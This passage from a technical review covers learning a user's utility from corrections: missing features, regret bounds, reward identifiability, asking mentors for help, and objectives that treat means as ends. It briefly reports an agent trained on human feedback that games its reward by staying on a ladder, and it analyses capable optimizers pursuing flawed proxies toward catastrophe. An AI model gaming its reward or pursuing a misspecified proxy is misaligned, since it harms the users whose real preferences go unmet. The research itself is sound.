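In their example, a person turned the cup upright, but the robot's objective covered only the table. With the ordinary update, the robot learned a false preference about the table and its arm oscillated, much as the recommender does. With the scaled update, the arm moved smoothly, but the robot still didn't learn to keep the cup upright. A recommender that ignored unexplained corrections would present (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) in every round, with a regret of 5.86 each time. Ignoring the corrections therefore keeps regret at the low end of the oscillating system's range, but the objective still leaves out something the user values.

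Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot's features may explain the latest correction fairly well even when the person wants something those features leave out. The robot will then treat the mismatch as noise. Adding features reduces the number of omissions but makes the remaining ones harder to detect, because a richer feature map can explain more corrections, and only a larger and more varied set of corrections will reveal what is missing.

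### Teaching a robot the missing feature

A robot that has detected a gap in its objective can ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), low confidence prompts the robot to ask for "feature traces". The person guides the arm from where the missing attribute is strong to where it is weak, such as from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away. A neural network learns a function whose value falls along every trace. The robot adds this function to its feature map with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to update the weight.

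This method separates learning what matters to the user from learning how much it matters. A system that learns from demonstrations of the whole task has to learn both at once. In tests with a physical robot arm whose objective lacked one of three features, the method learned a reward closer to the true one than a network trained on demonstrations did, regardless of the amount of data.

Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their results were much closer to those of experts than to random functions. But all twelve had a technical background, and the researchers had told them which feature to teach. The study therefore doesn't show whether people can identify and teach an attribute they noticed only because something felt wrong. Bobu and colleagues expect abstract attributes such as comfort to be hard to teach, since people may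 not know how to demonstrate them.

Learning a new feature after every unexplained correction can also be a mistake. Suppose a robot learned to avoid a laptop in one position, and someone then moves the laptop. The old feature no longer explains the person's corrections, but the robot doesn't need a second laptop feature. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023), the robot tests whether an existing feature would explain the correction if that feature had moved with the object. If so, the robot shifts the feature. It asks for a new one only if no existing feature passes the test.

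Lourenço and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two objects and two features. Their method requires a confidence threshold that designers tune in advance, and it assumes that each correction concerns only one feature. A user who restores diversity and well-being together violates that assumption. They also do not resolve how to tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people make corrections.

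Other methods look for gaps in a set of demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) relies on the fact that people keep an attribute steady across demonstrations when they are deliberately controlling it. If an attribute varies widely, the robot says in plain language that it is unsure about it and asks for demonstrations that address it. In a simulation and a study with a real arm, this recovered the reward significantly better than random requests did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same signal to choose which pairs of options to show the person, and explicitly assumes the robot already has a set of candidate features. Both methods help when the robot can measure an attribute but has too little evidence about its weight. That problem is easier than an attribute missing from the feature map.

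Language models can suggest features that the objective leaves out. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) uses a language model to propose features missing from the current reward, then checks whether a reward with those features explains the person's demonstrations. This check can confirm only features that make a difference in the demonstrations. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) instead has the person describe the missing features in words over several rounds, and uses their demonstrations to determine the weights. The argument for using language to identify the features is that a sentence can name the right set when one demonstrated movement is compatible with many.

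The table compares what the main approaches require.

| Approach | How the gap comes to light | What the person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the proxy (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | the person already knows about it | a ranking of all attributes by sensitivity, and a new proxy at each interval |
| Coactive critiquing | the corrections contradict each other | a reason that the system can turn into a measurement |
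| Scaled updates | the push is inefficient for every known feature | nothing more, but the attribute stays missing |
| Feature traces | the push is inefficient for every known feature | about ten guided movements from high to low values |
| Shifting old features (Lourenço and colleagues) | the push is inefficient until the feature moves with its object | corrections that concern one feature at a time |
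| Targeted demonstrations (Merker and colleagues) | a known attribute varies widely across demonstrations | new demonstrations that address it |

Of these approaches, only replacing the proxy is guaranteed to give the person the best output. Coactive critiquing has a regret bound, but that bound includes the loss from any attribute still missing.

All of them also depend on the user reacting to the missing attribute in some way. If the user always forgets well-being, equal weights on revenue, engagement and diversity can explain every correction, so a system that measures only those three detects no contradiction that would prompt a question about a missing attribute.

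## Whether low regret means that the utility has been learned

A system can have zero regret for years with the wrong weights, even if it measures everything the user values. Zero regret means that it chooses well from the options it meets. If it had recovered w*, it would also choose well from options it has never met.

### Zero regret with the wrong weights

Suppose outputs have two attributes. The user's weights are w* = (1, 1), and the system's estimate is (1, 0.1). At first, every round offers the same two options, and a third becomes available later.

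| Option | Utility | System's estimate of the utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| (2, −5), added later | −3 | 1.5 |

When only the first two options are available, the system always presents (1, 0), the best output. The user has nothing to correct, so the estimate never changes and regret stays at zero. Once (2, −5) is available, the system presents it, and the user loses 4 units of utility.

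The earlier rounds did not reveal the system's error. Let r be the weight of the second attribute divided by the weight of the first, which we assume is positive. The true r is 1, and the system's estimate is 0.1. A user's preference for (1, 0) over (0, 0.5) implies only that r is at most 2, which the system's estimate satisfies. But (1, 0) is better than (2, −5) only if r is above 0.2, and no earlier choice depended on whether it was.

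### Which errors in the weights matter

Some errors never cost the user anything. In coactive learning, doubling every weight changes no choice, so only the proportions matter.

Amin and colleagues derive the corresponding rule for repeated tasks where the total reward is a known task reward plus the person's unknown preferences. They call two sets of preferences behaviourally equivalent if both lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task. They prove (Proposition 1) that this happens exactly when the two sets differ by the same constant in every situation. The shares of time a person spends in the various situations always sum to 1, so the constant adds the same amount to the value of every way of behaving.

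A suitable task can expose any other difference between two sets of preferences. Its reward exactly cancels one set, so all behaviour is equally good under that set. Under the other set, at least two situations still differ in value, so a person in the worse one will move to the better one if they can. Doubling the preferences matters here because it changes how much they count against the task reward.

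Oki and Sakaue measure regret rather than the distance between the estimate and w* partly because choices can't accurately reveal components of w* that never affect which option is best. On their M-convex option sets, only the order of the weights matters, so a system with the weights (3, 2, 1) always picks the best option for a user with the weights (10, 2, 1). But if the choice is between one unit of the first attribute and two units of the second, the system values them at 3 and 4 and picks the second. The user values them at 10 and 4, and so loses 6.

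### When a system can recover the weights

Recovering the weights is easy if the system can design the tasks. Amin and colleagues (Theorem 1) do it by binary search:

1. In every situation, the person can either stay or move to a reference situation with a reward of 0.
2. The system sets a task reward for each situation, and the person demonstrates the best behaviour.
3. If the person stays, the sum of their preference and the task reward is at least 0. If they leave, it is at most 0.
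4. The system changes the task rewards to test the middle of each remaining range.

Suppose the person's preference for some situation is 0.3, and the system knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With a task reward of 0 the person stays, so the preference is at least 0. With a reward of −0.5 they leave, so it is at most 0.5. With −0.25 they stay, so it is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each demonstration halves the ranges for all situations at once, so seven are enough to find every preference to within 0.01. In general, finding them to within ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations.

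Most systems cannot choose their tasks, and in that case there is generally no guarantee that they will learn the person's utility. If the same task keeps coming back, the system can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, without learning anything more about the person's preferences.

Amin and colleagues prove that if no task could lead the system to make another mistake, however it breaks ties, then every weight is within ε of the true one, where ε is the largest loss that doesn't count as a mistake (Proposition 2). To prove this, they suppose that one weight is off by more than ε and construct a task that could cause a mistake. The task offers a choice between one unit of that attribute and nothing, and its reward cancels the system's whole estimate, which leaves the system indifferent between the two. Their true values differ by more than ε, so the system makes a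 mistake if it breaks the tie the wrong way.

This condition is much stronger than a long run without mistakes, and a system can't confirm it from its own record. The ellipsoid method limits the total number of mistakes, but a system that has made three mistakes in a million tasks may still make hundreds more.

Amin and colleagues also study an intermediate case, in which the options are fixed but the system can choose the task rewards. Here the result depends on a diversity score. To compute it, subtract the average option from each option and take the smallest singular value of the resulting matrix, which measures the variation in the direction where the options vary least. If the score is above 0, then by Theorem 4 there is a sequence of task rewards and tie-breaks, of length order d² log(d/ε), after which every weight is accurate to within

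ε · √((K − 1)/2) / (diversity score)

where K is the number of options and d the number of attributes. Since a small subset of very different options can stand in for the full set, a large K doesn't have to make this bound useless.

In the two-attribute example, the first two options have a score of 0 because they differ in only one direction. Whatever task rewards the system sets, it can learn only that the first weight minus half the second is 0.5. The weights (1, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0, −1) all satisfy this, but a user with the last pair would value (2, −5) highly. Adding (2, −5) to the options raises the score to about 0.58, and the formula then gives each weight to within about 1.7ε.

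### What the regret bounds cover when the options change

The preference perceptron's bound from Shivaswamy and Joachims holds for contexts in any order, so it still holds when (2, −5) arrives. But it allows more regret and more corrections, and both occur in the example if the user returns (1, 0) after every mistake.

| Round after the change | Weights | Output | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.1) | (2, −5) | 4 |
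| 2 | (0, 5.1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (1, 4.6) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 4 | (2, 4.1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 5 | (3, 3.6) | (1, 0) | 0 |

The user makes four corrections and loses 5.5 units in total. The loss is the same whether the new option arrives in round 2 or after 10,000 perfect rounds, because perfect rounds don't change the weights. A long history of corrections can increase the loss, as it can with a user whose utility changes. If the weights started at (1000, 100) instead of (1, 0.1), the system would present (2, −5) 20 times and the user would lose 80 units.

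After round 4, r is 1.2 instead of 1. Again the system has zero regret, and nothing prompts it to improve its estimate until the options change.

A learner can also have high regret without learning the utility. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) assumes that the user always shows the best option, and studies a learner that keeps every weight vector consistent with the user's past choices. The learner acts on the centre of this set, the vector whose largest angle to any other vector in the set is as small as possible. This gives the best worst-case guarantee for a single decision, but over T rounds the learner can lose utility in proportion to T (Theorem 2).

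This is because the centre can lie on the edge of the set. An adversary can then offer two options that are almost tied under the centre's weights but far apart under the user's. The learner makes a high-regret mistake, yet the user's choice rules out only a thin strip along the edge, so the adversary can do this repeatedly. Besbes and colleagues solve this by enclosing the set in a rounder cone, whose centre lies well inside it, so that a high-regret mistake always removes a substantial part of the cone.

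### Guarantees for a system that has stopped learning

Developers often learn weights from a collection of corrections and then deploy those weights unchanged. The regret bounds don't apply directly in this case, because they assume that the corrections continue. Online-to-batch conversion turns a regret bound into a guarantee for fixed weights, but it requires the contexts to be drawn independently from the same distribution.

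In the simplest version, the developers store the estimates w_1, …, w_T and deploy one of them at random. Each w_t is computed only from earlier rounds, without using the context in round t or the next user's request. The expected regret on the next request therefore equals the expected average regret during learning. In the content recommender with α = 0.5 and no slack, weights chosen this way after 6,400 rounds have an expected regret of at most 1 on a new request from the same distribution.

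Sakaue and colleagues instead deploy the average of all the estimates (Corollary 4.2). They bound its suboptimality loss, which is the margin by which the best option under the estimated weights beats the option the user chose. If each of the user's choices loses at most s units of utility, the expected loss of the averaged weights exceeds that of w* by at most order

(d ln T)/T + √(s · d ln T / T)

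treating the scale of the losses as constant. With perfect choices, only the first term remains, which shrinks faster than the 1/√T that Bärmann and colleagues had obtained.

The suboptimality loss differs from the utility the user loses. If the estimated weights were all zero, every option would tie and the suboptimality loss would be zero, even though the system might present any of them. A developer who wants to limit lost utility should therefore check which loss a batch guarantee covers.

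Neither version helps if the options change after deployment. If the training rounds never included (2, −5), the weights (1, 0.1) have zero expected regret on the training distribution but lose 4 units every time the new option appears. Even if the option had appeared in 1% of training rounds, their expected regret would be only 0.04.

The online bounds hold for any contexts, but only while corrections continue. Once corrections stop, the batch guarantees still apply if the contexts keep coming from the same distribution. Neither covers a system that meets new kinds of options after its corrections have stopped.

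*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes a more extreme version of this problem in inverse reinforcement learning. It considers rewards that depend on what happens after an action. Suppose pressing a button leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and the user values A at 1 and B at −1. The average is 0, but it would also be 0 if the values were −50 and 50, and many kinds of training data can't distinguish the two cases. If the button always leads to A after deployment, the system may expect a loss of 50 where the user would gain 1.

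*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result in general form. For every true reward, there is another that is indistinguishable from it in training but can take any value wherever the environment behaves differently in deployment than in training. The button example could not arise if the reward depended only on the current situation.

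Observing people in more than one environment can help identify their reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which experts in two environments determine the reward up to a constant. But this result requires the learned reward to fit both experts exactly. In one of the paper's examples, both experts are almost optimal under the learned reward, yet the reward performs very poorly in a third environment.

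### Checking which trade-offs the corrections have tested

Before changing the options, an evaluator can use the set of weights consistent with past corrections, from Besbes and colleagues, to check each new pair of options. If all the weights in the set rank the pair in the same order, the corrections have already settled that comparison. Otherwise, a system whose estimate fits every past correction can still choose wrongly.

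The table applies this check to the two-attribute example. At first, the user's choices show only that r is at most 2. After the user also prefers (1, 0) to (2, −5), r must lie between 0.2 and 2.

| New option, compared with (1, 0) | (1, 0) is better if | Settled by the first choices? | Settled after the choice against (2, −5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.4) | r is below 2.5 | yes | yes |
| (2, −10) | r is above 0.1 | no | yes |
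| (2, −3) | r is above 0.33 | no | no |
| (0, 0.8) | r is below 1.25 | no | no |

Besbes and colleagues also calculate how much regret the unsettled comparisons can cause. If the angle between the estimate and w* is less than 90°, the worst possible regret is the sine of that angle times the largest loss possible for options of a given size (Lemma 1). This worst case occurs when two options tie under the estimated weights. For (1, 0.1) and (1, 1), the angle is about 39°, so the worst possible regret is about 63% of the largest possible loss.

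The evaluator doesn't know w*, but can compute the uncertainty angle, which is the largest angle between the centre of the consistent set and any other vector in it. A system that acts on the centre loses at most the sine of this angle on any new options of that size (Theorem 1). In the example, the single choice against (2, −5) reduces the uncertainty angle from 77° to 26° and the worst-case loss from 97% to 44%. These calculations assume that the user makes no errors.

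The content recommender shows how easily corrections can leave a trade-off untested. With all four attributes in the feature map, two corrections reduced its regret from 5.86 to 0.06. But each correction changed revenue and engagement by equal amounts, and diversity and well-being by equal amounts, so they contained no information about how the user would trade revenue against engagement, or diversity against well-being. A user with the weights (1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5) would have gained as much from the same two corrections, but would have a regret of 2.42 afterwards. The regret of 0.06 was low partly because the starting weights happened to be equal within each pair.

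Designers can test such trade-offs before they widen the options. Asking a user to choose hypothetically between (1, 0) and (2, −5) loses no utility, and an honest answer narrows the range of possible weights as much as a real correction would. Market researchers already do this in choice-based conjoint analysis. Besbes and colleagues contrast that method with their own setting because the researcher chooses the product lists that consumers compare. The most useful questions concern pairs that the wider set would add and that the consistent weights rank differently. However, designers can ask only about options they have thought of, and a system that searches for its own outputs may find others.

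## What changes when the corrected system is a strong optimizer

Suppose developers replace the content recommender with one that can push its attributes much further, to a length of 100 or 1,000 instead of 10, while the user's weights stay at (1, 1, 1, 1). The utility of the best state, 2R, then rises from 20 to 200 or 2,000. The learning rule and its proof stay the same, but a given amount of lost utility is harder to rule out.

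### How the number of rounds grows with reach

Without slack, the preference perceptron's average regret is at most 2R‖w*‖/(α√T). With α = 0.5 and ‖w*‖ = 2, this is 8R/√T, so the bound falls to 1 after 64R² rounds.

This calculation assumes that corrections still close half the gap when the gap is a hundred times larger, which is doubtful because a person can read and change only a limited amount in one sitting. Suppose instead that the user can add at most 10 units of utility per correction. The worst output is 2R units below the best, so α is 10/(2R), which is 0.5 at R = 10 but only 0.005 at R = 1,000. Since R is in the numerator of the bound and α is in the denominator, the number of rounds now grows with the fourth power of R.

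| Reach R | Rounds until the bound is 1, with α = 0.5 | Rounds until the bound is 1, with at most 10 units gained per correction | Rounds that the worst case requires, with perfect corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 640,000 | 64 million | 160,000 |
| 1,000 | 64 million | 640 billion | 16 million |

The two middle columns are upper bounds, and real learning may be much faster. The last column rescales the worst case of Shivaswamy and Joachims, in which every round tests a new attribute. A deterministic system then loses 2R‖w*‖/√T per round even if the user always returns the best output, so the number of rounds needed to reach a given loss must grow with the square of R. The rest of the fourth power comes from α. The worst case doesn't show that this further growth is unavoidable, because its corrections are perfect.

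Even in an easy problem, if each correction yields only a fixed gain, a larger reach R greatly increases the user's total loss. Suppose the context never changes, the first output is the worst possible, and the system always presents the user's last correction. The user then loses a total of 30 units at R = 10, 2,100 at R = 100 and 201,000 at R = 1,000.

With a fixed number of attributes and no slack, reach matters less. The bound for the online Newton step is proportional to R/α, so, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of rounds grows in proportion to R if α is constant and to R² if the gain is fixed. If a person demonstrates the best behaviour after every large mistake, as in the model of Amin and colleagues, the limit on the number of mistakes grows only logarithmically with R. For ten attributes, a hundredfold increase in reach adds about 1,000 mistakes to the limit, but each mistake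 can be a hundred times as bad.

Part of the growth in the table comes from holding the tolerated loss at 1 unit. If we tolerate 5% of the best utility instead, and α stays at 0.5, then 6,400 rounds are enough at any reach. The losses that never disappear also grow in proportion to R:

| Source of the remaining loss | R = 10 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The user always forgets community well-being | 2.68 | 268 |
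| The user's weights drift by 0.001 per round (upper bound, bounded weights) | 3.6 | 360 |
| The system maximizes only revenue and engagement | 5.86 | 586 |
| Best utility, for comparison | 20 | 2,000 |

Whether to set the tolerance as a percentage or an absolute amount depends on what the units represent. A shop can accept losing 5% of its possible profit at any scale, but a hospital can't accept a hundred times as many injuries when its system becomes a hundred times as powerful.

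The proportions hold only if a larger reach scales every option up by the same factor. A stronger optimizer may instead find options with new trade-offs, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimizing an incomplete proxy can then lose far more than a fixed share of the best utility.

### What a small error in the weights can cost

Let δ be the length of the difference between w* and the system's estimate w_t. The system's output y_t scores at least as high as the best output y*_t under w_t, so the regret of the round is at most

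(w* − w_t)·(φ(x_t, y*_t) − φ(x_t, y_t)) ≤ 2Rδ

because two feature vectors of length at most R are never more than 2R apart. An error of 0.01 can therefore cost 0.2 units at R = 10 and 20 units at R = 1,000.

The following example reaches the limit. Suppose the estimate is (2, 0), the user's weights are (2, 0.01), and the options are (0, R) and (0, −R). Both options score 0 under the estimate, so the system may present (0, −R). The user values them at 0.01R and −0.01R, so the loss is 0.02R.

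The loss depends heavily on the shape of the option set. In the recommender, whose feasible states have a curved boundary, an error of the same size causes a loss of only about 0.025 units at R = 1,000. Large losses require two very different options that score almost equally under the estimate, and a system with more options is more likely to find such a pair.

### Why an average can hide irreversible harm

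A bound on average regret doesn't determine when the losses occur, which matters more as reach grows. An average regret of 1 could mean 320 complete failures in 6,400 rounds at R = 10. At R = 1,000, it could mean 32,000 complete failures in 64 million rounds, each a hundred times as bad. If a single failure is irreversible, the user may not be there for the later rounds that would bring the average down.

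Regret also leaves out damage that carries over between rounds. If one bad output permanently drives away half of the recommender's audience and lowers the best available utility per round from 20 to 10, the user loses about 100,000 units over the next 10,000 rounds, even if regret is zero in every round.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define a measure that includes this kind of loss. In the bandit problems they study, the loss in round t, written f_t, can depend on every action so far. Ordinary regret compares the learner's loss with

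Σf_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y)

This is the loss from choosing action y in round t, after the learner's own past actions X_1 to X_{t−1}. Policy regret replaces this comparison with

Σf_t(y, …, y)

which is the loss from having chosen y all along. If past actions have no effect on later losses, the two measures are the same.

If past actions affect later losses, a learner can lower its ordinary regret without learning anything useful. Arora and colleagues describe a learner that finds an action after which every option has the maximum loss. The learner then repeats that action, so no alternative ever looks better. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the environment adapts to the learner.

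No learner can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. To prove this, Arora and colleagues take an action y that the learner chooses first with some probability p above 0. They then construct an environment where choosing y in round 1 leads to a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does, and any other first choice leads to no loss at all. The learner's expected loss is about pT, while repeating any action other than y would have led to no loss. For example, a learner that picks its first action at random from ten options has an expected loss of about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, even though its ordinary regret is zero.

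A guarantee is possible if the environment has a bounded memory, meaning that the loss depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. The learner then repeats each action for a batch of τ rounds and treats the average loss of the batch as a single observation. Only the first m rounds of each batch still depend on the previous action. If the original algorithm has a regret of at most B(J) after J rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

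τB(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer batches reduce the second term because the learner changes its action less often, but the learner also gets fewer observations. For a choice among a fixed number of actions, the best balance gives a bound of order T^(2/3) instead of √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound works out to an average loss of 0.01 per round instead of 0.001. The learner doesn't need to know m.

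This result doesn't transfer directly to corrections because its benchmark is one action repeated in every round. Coactive regret uses the best output for each request, and a system can't repeat an output when every request is different. The result also relies on bounded memory, which means the effects of a mistake must wear off. That is a reasonable assumption when a mistake annoys a reader for a week, but not when a patient has had the wrong operation.

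### Letting an advisor take over

A learner that can discover a trap only by falling into it needs information from another source. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one environment, action a always earns a reward of 1, and action b leads to a state with no reward and no way out. In another, the effects of the two actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in can't guarantee a good result in both.

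Kosoy's solution is to let the learner delegate. In each round, it either acts itself or hands the decision to an advisor, whose action it then observes. The advisor must satisfy two conditions:

- It never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
- It takes a long-term optimal action with a probability of more than ε in every state.

The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It draws one according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds before drawing again. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before acting, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the learner delegates to the advisor.

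Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, which gives an effective planning horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Total regret is of order H^(3/4), and with high probability the learner delegates on the order of H^(1/4) times. For a horizon of a million rounds, ignoring all other factors, the regret is about 32,000, or 3% of the horizon, and the learner delegates about 32 times.

Those other factors in the regret bound are large, though. For N hypotheses, one is N^(3/2), which is 1,000 when N is 100. If we ignore the remaining factors, the bound for 100 hypotheses guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds a trillion rounds.

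This learner can do much better than the person it learns from, which the preference perceptron cannot do in the long run. The advisor only has to avoid traps and occasionally show the best action. If every action is safe, an advisor who acts at random meets both conditions. Delegating every round to that advisor would give poor results, but the learner's regret per round still goes to zero as the horizon grows. However, the learner must observe the rewards, and its list of hypotheses must include the true one.

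### Asking for help with unfamiliar inputs

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a list of hypotheses about the environment. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The round's payoff, which the agent never observes, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall performance is the product of its payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

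The product of the per-round chances of avoiding catastrophe matters because small risks accumulate. An agent with a 99.9% chance in each round has an excellent average, but its chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is only 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, and they require the agent to ask for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

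In general, no agent can both avoid catastrophe and ask its mentor few questions. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of time steps T, the worst-case regret approaches 1 (Theorem 4.1), which means that in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows all the inputs in advance.

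The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess in each of them and is wrong in about half. In the paper's construction, each wrong action then has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent takes so many wrong actions that its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 80,000.

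Two assumptions make the problem solvable. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. Second, the mentor's policy must satisfy local generalization, which means that applying the mentor's action for one input to another input changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between the inputs, for some constant L. For example, what a doctor does about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also safe for a similar spot of 3.1 mm.

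The algorithm uses a standard online learner to propose actions. It asks the mentor for the right action in a small, random share of rounds, and uses the answers to keep training the learner. It also asks whenever the input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor took the proposed action. The learner limits how often the agent is wrong, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits how bad each error is.

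*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where they can't return from some states. It measures regret by running the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point. An agent that falls into a permanent trap in the first round therefore accrues regret in every later round, as it would under policy regret.

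The proof shows that if an agent avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, it must also visit states with almost the same probabilities as the mentor. It therefore earns almost the same reward. If its catastrophe regret, summed over rounds, is at most ρ, its reward regret is at most (T + 1)ρ. The reward regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic and other factors, where n is the number of input dimensions.

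The table gives the number of questions the agent asks in the first million rounds, counting only the dependence on T. The last column shows how many rounds must pass before the agent has asked questions in only a tenth of them.

| Dimensions n | Questions, 2024 algorithm | Questions, 2025 algorithm | Rounds until a tenth are questions, 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 | 10⁴ |
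| 3 | 373,000 | 178,000 | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 | 10²² |

With ten dimensions, the mentor still answers more than half the time after a million rounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, and they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. They suggest that initial data could greatly reduce the number of questions, since their agent has to learn everything by asking.

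The number of questions also has a term that grows with the nth power of the distance between the two most different inputs the agent meets. For n = 3, if a more capable agent meets inputs ten times as far apart, that term is 1,000 times as large.

The algorithm also depends on measuring distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The distance measure must reflect every difference that affects safety, although the algorithm doesn't need a feature map that contains everything the user values. If the measure ignores patients' allergies, for example, the algorithm can treat an allergic patient as a familiar case.

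Finally, the guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent that matches a careless mentor has low regret and still causes catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

### When a system mistakes means for ends

The guarantees above concern mistakes in individual actions. A system that plans many steps ahead can also go wrong because of a small mistake in its objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies objectives that reward a step towards a goal as if it were part of the goal. For example, if someone chooses vegetables over ice cream for their health, an assistant may conclude that they prefer the taste of vegetables.

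Their model has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. When the system tries to leave, it succeeds with only a small probability ε per step.
- The instrumental state comes next and has a reward of −1. The system can stay there or move on.
- The terminal state has a large reward M, after which the system returns to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy always moves on from the instrumental state and earns an average of 0.97 per step. The worst policy stays in that state forever and earns −1.

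The instrumental state has a low reward but a high value, where value includes the rewards that a person expects to follow. Its value is 97 units higher than the common state's, and the terminal state's value is 99 units higher than the common state's. If the learned objective is a weighted average of reward and value, a weight of just over 2% on value is enough to make the worst policy optimal in this example. At 3%, staying in the instrumental state earns 1.94 per step under the learned objective, compared with 1.00 for moving on.

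Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens with any fixed weight on value, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough (Theorem 1). They expect similar problems wherever a system can visit highly rewarding states only rarely but can easily stay in a state that is only a step toward them.

Ordinary reward learning can produce such an objective. People usually choose between options with the future in mind, but a standard method attributes each choice to the options' immediate rewards. If people compare single steps with the future in mind and the data are unlimited, the method learns the value of each state and treats it as a reward (Theorem 2). In the three-state example, this leads to the worst policy for any M slightly above 1 when ε = 0.01.

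A user may well correct the system by returning a better next step rather than a better complete plan. If the system uses the learned score only to choose the next step, the score can reasonably include expected future benefit. But a planner that adds up such scores over many steps counts the same future benefit repeatedly. The regret bounds for single outputs don't cover this use.

There is some evidence of this outside the model. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained from human feedback to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. But the theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition of mixing reward and value is probably too restrictive for real settings.

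### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how much a designer would have to tell a highly capable agent to make its objective safe. The designer fixes a proxy that scores outcomes. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

A policy chosen without any information is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. A capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary objective is much more dangerous, because it can rearrange the world to suit that objective. In the analysis, an outcome counts as catastrophic if expected utility falls below a threshold V†, which lies between the expected utilities of these two cases.

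Theorem 1 states that a proxy that keeps utility at or above V† must contain at least

(1/p) · KL(V† ‖ v)

bits of information about the designer's true preferences. Here v is close to the utility that results from maximizing an arbitrary objective, with an allowance for its variation. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities V† and v, a measure of how different they are. The attainability p is the highest expected probability, over all outcomes, with which a fully informed agent could bring about a particular outcome.

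If V† = 0.5 and v = 0.001, the second factor is about 4 bits. If no outcome is attainable with a probability above one in a billion, the designer must provide at least 4 billion bits. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 billion such choices. The number is so large because any one safe outcome the designer names will probably turn out to be impossible, so the agent needs a long list of alternatives.

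The apparent contradiction with the regret bounds, under which a user can convey four weights in a modest number of corrections, comes from different assumptions about preferences. In coactive learning, utility is a weighted sum of known attributes, so each correction provides information about every possible output. Theorem 1 assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same utility, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about another.

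Real preferences are probably somewhere in between. People's judgments of familiar outcomes have a lot in common, which favours the regret bounds. But a strong optimizer may look for outcomes unlike any the user has judged, and a weighted sum that fitted earlier corrections may not fit them. The lower bound covers any method of producing a proxy, including learning from human choices, but only if preferences have the structure the theorem assumes.

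Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for an agent that maximizes its proxy score minus a penalty for moving away from the harmless uninformed policies. Under mild conditions, however few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and optimization strength together do better than those policies (Theorem 3). The theorem doesn't provide a practical way to find that strength.

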